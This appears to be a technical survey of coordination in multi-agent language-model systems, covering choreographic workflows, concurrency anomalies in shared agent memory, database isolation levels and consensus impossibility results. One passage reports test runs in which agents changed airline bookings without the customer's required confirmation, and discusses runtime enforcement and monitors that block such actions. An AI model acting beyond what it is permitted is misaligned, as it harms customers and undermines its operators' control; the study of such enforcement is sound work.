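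ZipperGen's grammar cannot express "take whichever message comes first". A workflow cannot ask two search agents the same question and continue with the faster answer, although this would be a sensible way to save time. Raft could not be written in this style either, since it depends on timeouts and on which candidate first wins a majority. The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* calls choreographies too weak for practical distributed protocols, but a concise and elegant way to describe how agents interact.

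A type checker cannot examine a language model, so the model's side of a protocol has to be enforced at run time. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does this for a single agent by offering it only the tools that are legal in the current state of the conversation. When a programmer defines a protocol, the paper's library checks that the conversation can reach an end from every state.

Sikaroudi tested this on 50 simulated airline tasks. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes a booking, and Concordat withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer said it. The simulated customers were instructed to object the first time the agent asked for confirmation, on the grounds that they had already said what they wanted. An ordinary agent with the rule only in its prompt broke it in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of the 50 tasks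 with GPT-4.1. With Concordat, neither model broke the rule.

That zero was guaranteed, because the same test for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The test is also crude and would accept "yes, but not that one". Task success is more informative, and enforcement did not significantly reduce it. With enforcement, the agent completed 22 tasks instead of 20 using GPT-4.1, and 105 instead of 112 using Haiku. These results are much better than those of the monitors in Dantas and colleagues' review that blocked unsafe actions but left most tasks unfinished.

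### Workflows that a model writes

When nobody knows in advance how to divide up the work, ZipperGen lets a planning model write a new workflow while the program is running. The software checks the workflow, derives the agents' programs from it and runs them. The deadlock-freedom theorem applies as it would to a workflow written by a person. The model only has to follow the grammar and get the types right, whereas if it wrote the agents' programs separately, it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch.

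Bollig and colleagues tried this with a small arithmetic task. A model had to write a workflow that divided the calculation

(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*)

among three calculator agents, with *x* equal to 2 or 3. If *x* was 3, the last fraction would require division by zero, and the whole result should then count as 0. Each model had ten runs with up to eight attempts in each:

| Model | Runs with an accepted workflow | Average attempts | Runs with the correct result |
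|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 4.1 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3.1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong result. They treated only the fraction as 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 was the best of these models at writing valid workflows and made four of the six errors. Today's models are much stronger, so the acceptance rates are out of date. A better model would also make fewer errors like those six, but ZipperGen's checks would still not detect them.

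A generated workflow runs separately from the workflow that requested it and cannot read that workflow's variables. However, it can call any tool the programmer has made available, including tools that change things in the outside world.

### What agent teams get wrong

Deadlocks and mismatched messages may cause only a minority of failures. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, classified 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks for building agents. Sixteen were orchestration faults and six were concurrency faults, together about 5%. In one of these 22, AutoGen's workflow manager mishandled a loop, so the run ended before any agent started. Mismatches between a framework and the models it calls accounted for 48 bugs, more than twice as many.

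Developers' reports about agent systems show a similar pattern. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub repositories. An external tool or service failed in 26% of them, and the agent misused a tool in another 15%. In ZipperGen, these failures would happen inside actions, which the theorems assume return usable values.

Recorded runs provide a third kind of evidence. MAST, a widely used classification of failures in agent teams, has a public collection of 1,642 runs. According to a recount in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), 53% of the runs contain "inter-agent misalignment". This category includes agents that ignore what another agent told them, withhold information or fail to ask for clarification, which can happen even when all the messages arrive in the right order and with the right types. The other two categories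 are problems with specifications or system design (58%) and problems with checking results or stopping (55%). Many runs belong to more than one category.

*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that 75% of the failures in its tests were silent, meaning that the agents finished normally and gave a plausible but useless answer. A proof of deadlock-freedom does not rule out such failures.

The objection that coordination proofs address a minority of failures is probably right, at least for the failures that people have counted. Estimates of the size of that minority vary widely between studies. Zhang, Zhang and Tan attribute 54% of the bugs in their sample to crashes or errors, while *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) puts crashes at 5.5% of its sample and finds more hangs and wrong results than in deep-learning frameworks. Bug reports also contain only what somebody noticed and described, so a rare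 deadlock that disappears on a second try may never be reported.

Studies that start from failed runs can miss coordination errors. In Sikaroudi's first test under pressure with Haiku, the ordinary agent changed bookings without permission in 13 tasks, yet the benchmark gave full marks for eight of them because the final booking was the expected one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs with incorrect results and acknowledges in its conclusion that this leaves out problems in correct runs. This method would miss a payment sent before its approval whenever the approval would have come anyway. Ruling out this type of error requires a proof about the order of events, and the rule to be proved is easy to state.

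*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* argues against waiting for better models, because agents that work at the same time have to coordinate however intelligent they are. Better models should misunderstand each other less often, which would leave timing to cause a larger share of the remaining failures. They may also write frameworks with fewer timing bugs, so the paper's argument supports keeping coordination correct but doesn't show that ZipperGen is the way to do it.

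ZipperGen's guarantee also requires every agent to run the program derived for it, which is reasonable inside one company. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private, and finds failures that have no counterpart in MAST, whose teams share an orchestrator and a workspace. If a supplier's agent runs its own software, the buyer can check its messages against the protocol but cannot make it send the next message the protocol requires.

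Even inside one company, the theorems cover only the messages agents send each other. In the review workflow, Reviewer and Executor may work at the same time, and if their tools edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's changes even if every message arrives as planned.

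## Language-model agents that share memory

Sajjad Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives the example of a team of agents booking a trip. One agent reads the travel date, 14 June, from a shared record and spends several seconds writing a reservation request. Meanwhile, the user has another agent move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June, although no agent made a mistake and no component failed.

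Khan constructed this example, but *CoAgent* reports a similar failure on a real cluster of servers. One agent had to find and repair services running a faulty version of their software. Another had to create a trial copy of one service, at whatever version it was running. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy used the faulty version and was ready to receive users' traffic at the next release. The agents changed different objects, so giving each agent its own objects to edit would not have helped.

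### Four anomalies

In Khan's model, agents share a memory made of cells and a registry of available tools. Each operation has three phases:

1. **Read:** the agent copies the values of some cells and the current list of tools.
2. **Generate:** the language model works out what to write and which tools to call.
3. **Write:** all the operation's changes to the shared memory take effect at one moment.

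Suppose that one agent's operation reads cell *c* at time *r* and writes its results at time *w*, and that another agent writes to *c* at time *u*. Stale generation occurs if

*r* < *u* < *w*

and the other agent wrote a different value from the one the first agent had read. The definition is strict. It also counts a date that changes to 21 June and back to 14 June before the booking, although the flight is then correct.

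| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a cell between an operation's read and its write | The agent books the old date |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears from the registry after the agent has planned to use it | The airline withdraws its booking tool while the agent is writing the request |
| Causal cascade | An operation survives although the system has undone another one that it relied on | The system cancels the flight but keeps the hotel booked for its arrival date |
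| Tool-effect reordering | Tool calls take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended | The confirmation email goes out before the payment |

### How databases treat the same problem

A database's isolation level defines how much concurrent transactions may affect one another. *Serialisability* requires the result to match some order in which the transactions run one at a time. The faulty trial copy violates it, because neither order leaves a faulty copy. If the repair runs first, the copy is made from the repaired version, and if the copying runs first, the repair finds the copy and fixes it.

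The flight booking can satisfy serialisability, because booking the flight first and changing the date afterwards gives the same result. But if the agent that changes the date also checks for a flight to rebook and finds none, neither order gives the same result, because whichever agent ran second would have seen the other's change. This anomaly is called *write skew*. *Snapshot isolation*, a weaker level than serialisability, allows it. Each transaction reads from a snapshot taken when it starts, and the database rejects it only if another transaction has since changed something that it also writes. Here, one agent writes the date and the other writes the flight, so both succeed.

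Both versions of the story count as stale generation, so preventing it is a stricter requirement than serialisability in this case. An accurate snapshot is not enough to prevent it, since the date was correct when the agent read it, and Khan also confirmed this with a model checker.

Agents differ from database transactions mainly in speed. *Position* notes that a transaction takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds or minutes, so waiting or restarting loses much more time. Khan adds that the classical theory has no counterpart to a changing set of tools, and that it assumes a database can undo a failed transaction's effects, whereas a sent email cannot be undone.

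### Lock first, or check at the end

With locking, the booking could go like this:

1. The flight agent locks the date and reads 14 June.
2. The other agent tries to change the date and has to wait.
3. The flight agent books 14 June and releases the lock.
4. The other agent changes the date to 21 June, sees the booking and arranges a new flight.

*Serialisable snapshot isolation*, as Khan implements it, lets both agents work and checks for conflicts at the end:

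1. The flight agent reads 14 June, and the software notes that this is version 1 of the date.
2. The other agent changes the date to 21 June, which becomes version 2.
3. The flight agent tries to commit its request. The software sees that the date has changed and rejects the request.
4. The flight agent reads 21 June, generates a new request and books that date.

Locking shared memory makes other agents wait while one agent completes a whole generation. Checking for conflicts at the end can waste that generation if the check fails. The check also works only if the agent waits for it to pass before taking an action such as booking a flight, because rejecting the agent's output doesn't undo a booking it made while generating.

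### How far the proofs reach

Khan defined the anomalies in TLA+ and used its model checker to find a short run that exhibits each one. The proofs consist of 274 obligations checked in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They show that the detectors, the programs that search logs for anomalies, implement their formal definitions exactly. An ordinary log does not record which operations the system undid, so the detector for causal cascades uses a broader definition and can raise false alarms.

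The proofs are most extensive for stale generation. Locking and serialisable snapshot isolation always prevent it, and refinement proofs connect both results to Rust programs. Khan calls these programs "deployed", but they are reference programs written for the study and not part of a product. The proofs assume operations run one at a time, so they also rely on Rust's standard lock to stop threads from running operations simultaneously.

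For the other anomalies, Khan verified smaller programs:

- Against causal cascades, the program records what each operation relied on. If it undoes one operation, it also undoes everything that depended on it.
- Against reordering, the program makes each tool call take effect in the order the agent issued it.
- Against phantom tools, the program fixes a tool's definition when the agent reads the registry. This keeps the definition stable but cannot keep an airline's service running.

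In sets of 1,000 artificial scenarios, each anomaly occurred every time without its defence and never with it. Khan also used the output of live models to test the defence against cascades. In 600 sessions, a supervising model withdrew 120 plans that another agent had already acted on. The results of all 120 plans survived without the defence, and none survived with it.

### How often it happens, and what prevention costs

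Khan ran three small teams of GPT-4o agents, 100 times each:

| Team | How the agents work | Runs with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor | The executor reads the plan after the planner has written it | 1% |
| Reporter, triager and engineer | They pass on a support ticket, but their reads and writes can overlap | 35% |
| Editor and reviewer | Both read a document before either of them writes | 100% |

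Khan designed the first and last teams as extremes, so their rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. Other evidence suggests that its frequency depends almost entirely on how a team shares data. Khan found no stale generation in 600 runs from the MAST collection of agent failures, but few of those runs contained the pattern of shared reads and writes needed for it to occur. Among six teams modelled on public templates, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 runs of the team with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 runs of the five teams without shared memory.

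In a repeat of the three-team experiment, locking eliminated stale generation. Snapshot isolation eliminated it for two teams but left it in 3% of the ticket runs, because this version skipped the check for operations that wrote nothing. An agent could therefore read an old ticket and pass its conclusion to another agent unchecked. For the editor and reviewer, both methods prevented stale generation by discarding the reviewer's result in every run.

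Snapshot isolation cost about as much as no protection in this experiment, but that figure looks better than it is because the method did not produce a usable review. Locking also added little cost for two of the teams. For the ticket team, it cost 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A later study of 270 runs found that serialisable snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8% with the planner and executor. The software rejected 5% of commits at random, so the figure depends on that setting and not on real conflicts. When Khan varied the number of conflicts, each rejection required about one extra generation. Token use therefore rises by roughly half if half the commits fail.

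*CoAgent* tested ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. Checking for conflicts at the end took longer than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run and saved almost no time, because agents read widely at the start and then needed to change things that other agents had locked.

### A to-do list that disappeared

ByteDance's deer-flow is a widely used agent application built on the LangGraph framework. Khan describes a bug report from May 2026 in which a to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. By default, LangGraph replaces the old value of a shared item with the latest one, so when a later step sent an update with an empty to-do field, it silently overwrote the list.

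Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items, and the program kept both once it used a rule for merging updates. A Verus proof about a model of LangGraph's shared data shows that a rule that adds new items to the old ones never loses any. In deer-flow itself, the merging rule conflicted with another component that had declared the same list with a different type.

This is a lost update, but not stale generation in the strict sense, because it doesn't depend on when the later step read the list. It can happen even when the model is fast and only one agent works at a time, so it is weak evidence that long generation times are dangerous. A test of Letta, which lets agents share blocks of memory, is more relevant. Four agents at a time each added a step to a shared plan, and 18 of 24 additions were lost.

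Khan found no strict case of stale generation in a deployed framework. LangGraph and Letta reload shared data before each generation, which Khan considers enough to prevent stale generation, but the data could still change while a generation is running.

Reordering was easier to reproduce. GPT-4o-mini requested several dependent steps at once, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. LangGraph's standard component ran them at the same time, and in 22 of 30 turns they took effect in the wrong order. The conversation log still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the error. When Khan ran the calls one at a time, in the order the model had issued them, none of 33 sets from two models took effect out of order. Khan simulated the tools' delays, so the test shows that the fault exists but not how often it occurs in use.

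### When the same input gives different outputs

Khan's model assumes that a language model's output is a function of its input, but in practice the same prompt can produce different answers. The proofs still hold, because they don't depend on what an operation writes. They guarantee that nothing the operation read has changed by the time it writes.

The assumption matters when someone concludes that a stale value affected the outcome. To test this, Khan gave agents the same prompt with the old and the new value and compared their decisions:

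| Agent | Cases in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| Agent setting a ticket's priority, in a controlled test | 150 of 200 |
| Reviewer | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer | 18 of 33 |
| Editor | 0 of 100 |

The editor wrote its text without relying on what it had read, so all 100 alarms about it were harmless. The "old value" for the reviewer, engineer and editor was an empty cell. This left the reviewer with nothing to review, whereas a slightly outdated document might have mattered less.

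Reads that the software does not record are a bigger gap. If the old date is still in the agent's context from an earlier step, the check can pass and the agent can still book 14 June. *CoAgent* cites S-Bus, a system that uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read. On a set of programming tasks, it missed 74% of the reads.

### Undoing, holding back, merging and repairing

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes the travel-booking workflow that Khan adapted. The system pairs each step with another that reverses its effect. If the third step fails, the system reverses the second and then the first, so a failed flight booking also cancels the hotel. This helps against causal cascades when every step is reversible. But a changed date triggers no reversal unless one of the system's checking agents detects the mismatch, because no step has failed.

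*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays actions that cannot be reversed. It makes a refundable reservation immediately but holds the confirmation email until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If an earlier change has made the date stale, it cancels the reservation and discards the email. In 500 attempts to send an email from a workflow that had to be abandoned, *Atomix* sent none, whereas a system that only reverses completed steps sent 400. The protection depends on correct labels, and 300 of 500 emails were sent when the researchers deliberately mislabelled them.

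*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) lets agents edit the same code without locks, using data structures that merge all edits into the same text on every machine. All 600 test runs ended with identical copies, but an inspection of 60 suggested that 5–10% had conflicts in meaning, such as two declarations of the same variable. In the trip example, this method would ensure that every agent eventually sees the same date and the same flight, but not that the flight matches the date. In tests, the method was up to 21% faster than working in sequence on some tasks and up to 39% slower on others.

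*CoAgent* uses the fact that many changes are harmless. It fixes the agents' order in advance. When one agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software notifies the later agent, whose language model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the trial-copy case, the agent corrected the version with a single command 6.4 seconds after the change, whereas starting again took about 29 seconds. Over the ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, but used 15% more tokens. The proof of serialisability assumes that the model judges each change correctly, but it misjudged the change in 5 of 100 trials.

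## What no coordination protocol can guarantee

*CoAgent* avoids some conflicts by fixing the agents' order in advance. Agents that must decide something together, such as which of two designs to use, need a protocol for reaching agreement, or *consensus*. Two theorems from the 1980s limit what such a protocol can guarantee when agents may crash or send false messages. Both theorems hold no matter how capable the agents are, but only under assumptions that a designer can often change.

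### One possible crash and no clock

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), consider two or more processes that each start with an input of 0 or 1. Each may later decide on 0 or 1 and cannot then change its decision. The model assumes that:

- the processes are deterministic;
- every message eventually arrives, exactly once, but after any delay and in any order;
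- at most one process crashes;
- the processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one.

A protocol must never let two processes decide on different values. Both 0 and 1 must also be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always decides 0. By the theorem, every deterministic protocol that meets these requirements has a run in which no process ever decides.

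The proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that some protocol always decides. A state is *bivalent* if both outcomes are still possible from it. At least one starting state must be bivalent. Otherwise the inputs would fix the outcome, and changing one input at a time would lead to a pair such as 100, which gives 0, and 110, which gives 1. These differ only in the second process's input. If that process crashes before doing anything, the others behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which contradicts the claim that the inputs fix the outcome.

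The next step shows that the scheduler can always deliver a waiting message *m* and keep both outcomes open, perhaps after letting other steps happen first. If it could not, there would be a state and a step *s* such that delivering *m* at once fixes one outcome, say 0, while taking *s* and then delivering *m* fixes the other. There are two cases:

- If *m* and *s* involve different processes, their order makes no difference, as in the swap lemma for reactors. The same state would then lead only to 0 and only to 1.
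- If both involve the same process, suppose that it pauses before either step. The others must eventually decide without it, since it may have crashed. But it can then wake up and take either path, and one of them contradicts their decision.

The scheduler can therefore give every process its turn, deliver the oldest message waiting for it each time, and still keep both outcomes possible forever. In this run, no process crashes and every message arrives. The processes never decide because one of them could crash, so the others must be able to decide without it if it goes silent.

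Only liveness fails here; a protocol can still guarantee that no two processes decide differently. The theorem also does not establish how often the endless run occurs. Fischer and colleagues write that their result does not make the problem unsolvable in practice, and they call for more realistic assumptions about timing.

### Ways round the theorem

One way to guarantee a decision is to assume that message delays eventually become bounded. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines this in two ways: either a limit on delay exists but is unknown, or the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment on. Its protocols never allow disagreement, however late messages are, and they reach a decision once the limit has held for long enough.

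A protocol needs at least 2*t* + 1 processes to survive *t* crashes under partial synchrony. If four processes must survive two crashes, any two must be able to decide without the others. When messages between two pairs are slow, each pair may assume the other has crashed and decide differently. With five processes, three can be required for a decision, and any two groups of three share at least one process. Raft relies on majorities for the same reason.

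Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), put the assumption into a separate component. A *failure detector* gives each process a list of others that it suspects of having crashed. The lists may be wrong infinitely often. Consensus is possible if a majority of processes keep running and the detector eventually meets two conditions:

- *Completeness:* some working process permanently suspects each crashed process.
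- *Accuracy:* at least one working process is no longer under suspicion by any other.

A simple detector expects regular "I am alive" messages. When one is late, the detector suspects the sender. If the message then arrives, the detector withdraws the suspicion and waits longer next time. If the detector never meets the two conditions, the processes may fail to decide, but no two of them will reach different decisions.

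A third way is to use chance. In Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, the protocol runs in rounds. With three processes, of which one may crash, each round works like this:

1. Each process sends its preferred value to all three, including itself, and waits for two votes.
2. If both votes are for the same value *v*, it sends "ratify *v*". Otherwise it sends "no majority". It then waits for two of these messages.
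3. If both say "ratify *v*", it decides on *v*. If only one does, it adopts *v* as its preference. If neither does, it flips a coin to choose its next preference.

Two processes cannot ratify different values in the same round, because that would take four votes. If one process decides on *v*, any other process that finishes the round has heard from two of the three, so it has received at least one "ratify *v*". All of them then prefer *v* and decide on it in the next round.

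If no process decides, the coin flips may make the preferences match. When all three processes flip, their coins match a quarter of the time. Runs in which the preferences never match still exist, so the impossibility theorem still holds, but their total probability is zero (Aspnes, 2003, *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*). The protocol can be slow, since the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of processes.

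### Three generals and one traitor

A crashed process only falls silent. A *Byzantine* process may do anything, including telling different participants different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe a commander who sends an order to lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's. Without signatures, *n* generals can guarantee this with up to *f* traitors only if

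*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Three generals therefore cannot cope with one traitor. The table shows two situations that look identical to Lieutenant 1:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |
| What Lieutenant 2 reports to Lieutenant 1 | "retreat" | "retreat" |

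If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell this case from the one where the commander is the traitor, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey its own order and retreat, so when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant reports the order it received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so a false report from the traitor can't change the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same result.

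Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, and the bound for larger groups follows from this. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each simulating two of the six.

Signatures remove the ambiguity because Lieutenant 2 can no longer forge an order from the commander. If Lieutenant 1 sees the commander's signature on both "attack" and "retreat", it knows that the commander is the traitor. Both lieutenants hold the same two signed orders and can apply a fixed rule, such as "retreat if the orders conflict". Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for signed messages tolerates any number of traitors, provided that the generals can detect a missing message, which requires a known limit on delays and roughly synchronised clocks. Dwork and colleagues prove that with only partial synchrony, consensus needs 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* traitors, even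 with signatures.

### Do these limits bind teams of language-model agents?

Kiran Gopinathan argues in *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* that both theorems apply to agents building software together, however capable the models become. A prompt such as "make an app to track recipes" fits many different programs. If several agents build parts of the app at once, all the parts must fit the same program, which Gopinathan treats as a consensus problem.

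The comparison works for choices that affect several agents. If the networking agent picks a library, the agent that joins the parts together has to work with that library's style of interface. But many of the choices a prompt leaves open, such as how to sort the recipes, affect only one agent. A plan can also settle shared choices before the work starts. It needs to remove only the ambiguity that agents share, even if Gopinathan is right that only code removes all ambiguity. Consensus becomes necessary when agents learn different things as they work, for example when one finds that the chosen library is broken.

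Delays and crashes are realistic assumptions for a team of agents left to itself. An agent typically reads its messages only after it finishes a stretch of reasoning or a tool call, which may take any length of time. It may also start a script that never ends, or kill its own process. The impossibility theorem excludes timeouts, but developers can add them. In the post, Gopinathan mentions partial synchrony and suggests that agents use the Unix command "ps", which lists running processes, as a failure detector, while acknowledging that this would miss an agent stuck in an endless tool call. A time limit would catch it. An agent wrongly taken for dead may still resume and write to a shared file, so the file needs a fence like the one in Brooker's lease client.

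A team can also avoid the theorem's limit by having one supervisor make every shared decision. Gopinathan objects that when a supervisor merges one agent's work, other agents may have to discard work that conflicts with it. This is a real drawback, but it does not prevent agreement. The team gets stuck only while the supervisor is down, and a supervisor that saves its decisions can continue after a restart. The theorem matters again if another agent has to take over without knowing whether the supervisor has crashed or is only slow.

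Language models also usually choose their words by random sampling, whereas the theorem covers only deterministic processes. Sampling does not guarantee agreement either, because the agents' choices may still be too predictable to break a tie. Suppose two agents prefer different libraries, and in each round each agent independently keeps its choice or switches to the other's. They agree once exactly one of them switches. This takes two rounds on average if each switches with probability 50%, but about 50 rounds if each switches with probability 1%, or if each switches with probability 99%. Gopinathan reports seeing agents undo each other's design decisions in this kind of loop. A coin flip in the surrounding software would break the tie more reliably than the models' own sampling.

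The Byzantine part of the argument is weaker. The post gives the bound as *n* > 3*f* + 1, which would require five agents to handle one traitor. The correct bound is *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, so four are enough. The post's next sentence fits the correct bound, saying that agreement is impossible if more than (*n* − 1)/3 agents misunderstand the prompt. But a misunderstanding is usually much milder than treachery. The proof for three generals depends on a traitor who can tell different participants different things. An agent that misreads the prompt and writes its misreading in a shared file tells everyone the same thing, so even in a team of three, two agents that understood the prompt can outvote it.

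Voting has a different weakness, which the theorem does not address. Agents that run the same model may misread a prompt in the same way and agree on the wrong program. Tests against the user's requirements help more than voting does in this case. Gopinathan points out that a test can turn a misunderstanding into something like a crash, because the agent stops or corrects itself. This helps because, under partial synchrony, five participants can tolerate two crashes but only one Byzantine fault. The benefit is limited to misunderstandings that a test detects.

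In experiments, agents have failed to agree even when neither theorem rules out agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no preference for any number. Messages arrived on time, and 600 of the runs had no traitors. A simple rule, such as "everyone adopts the lowest number proposed in the first round", would have succeeded in all of those runs. The agents succeeded in 41.6% of them, and most failures were timeouts. Of the two small models tested, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Removing a warning about possible traitors raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%.

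These failures show that agents may not follow a correct protocol even when one exists. They do not support the claim that capability is irrelevant, since better models may well fail less often. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used ordinary software to enforce part of a protocol. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents and a varying number of traitors, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, a filter removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest, where *f* was the number of traitors. With two traitors and the standard sampling setting, the filter raised agreement from 1 run in 10 to all 10. The traitors always pushed towards extreme numbers, which this filter is designed to remove, and a subtler traitor might evade it.

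Gopinathan's central point holds in a narrower form: however intelligent they are, deterministic agents cannot guarantee agreement when delays have no limit and one agent may crash undetected. A capable agent can, however, choose a protocol with timeouts, as human engineers do. Someone still has to decide whether the team should wait when a timeout is wrong or risk two agents acting on different decisions. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, Meiklejohn (2026) similarly argues that the coordination problems are the same as those in distributed systems, but adds that the known solutions need adapting because language models make errors of meaning.

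### Properties that no algorithm can decide for every program

Verification is also limited, because no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever sends an email. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite. The program would stop without sending anything if the checker returned "yes" and send an email if it returned "no", so either answer would be wrong.

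Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, generalises this. If some programs compute results with a given property and others do not, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its results have that property. Any sound proof system therefore leaves some true statements about programs without a proof, because otherwise an algorithm could search through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the question. More capable AI can find more proofs, but it cannot remove this limit.

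The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as IronFleet's servers or the CompCert compiler. Verification tools work by giving up some generality. Many model checkers accept only models they can reduce to finitely many states. Type checkers reject some programs that would have worked. Proof assistants rely on people or AI systems to find a proof and only check it, and an algorithm can always do that check.

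Developers can also write programs that are easier to verify. If all of an agent's emails have to pass through code that refuses unapproved ones, as with the high-risk tools in Fang's example, a proof may need to show little more than that this code works correctly and that no email can bypass it.
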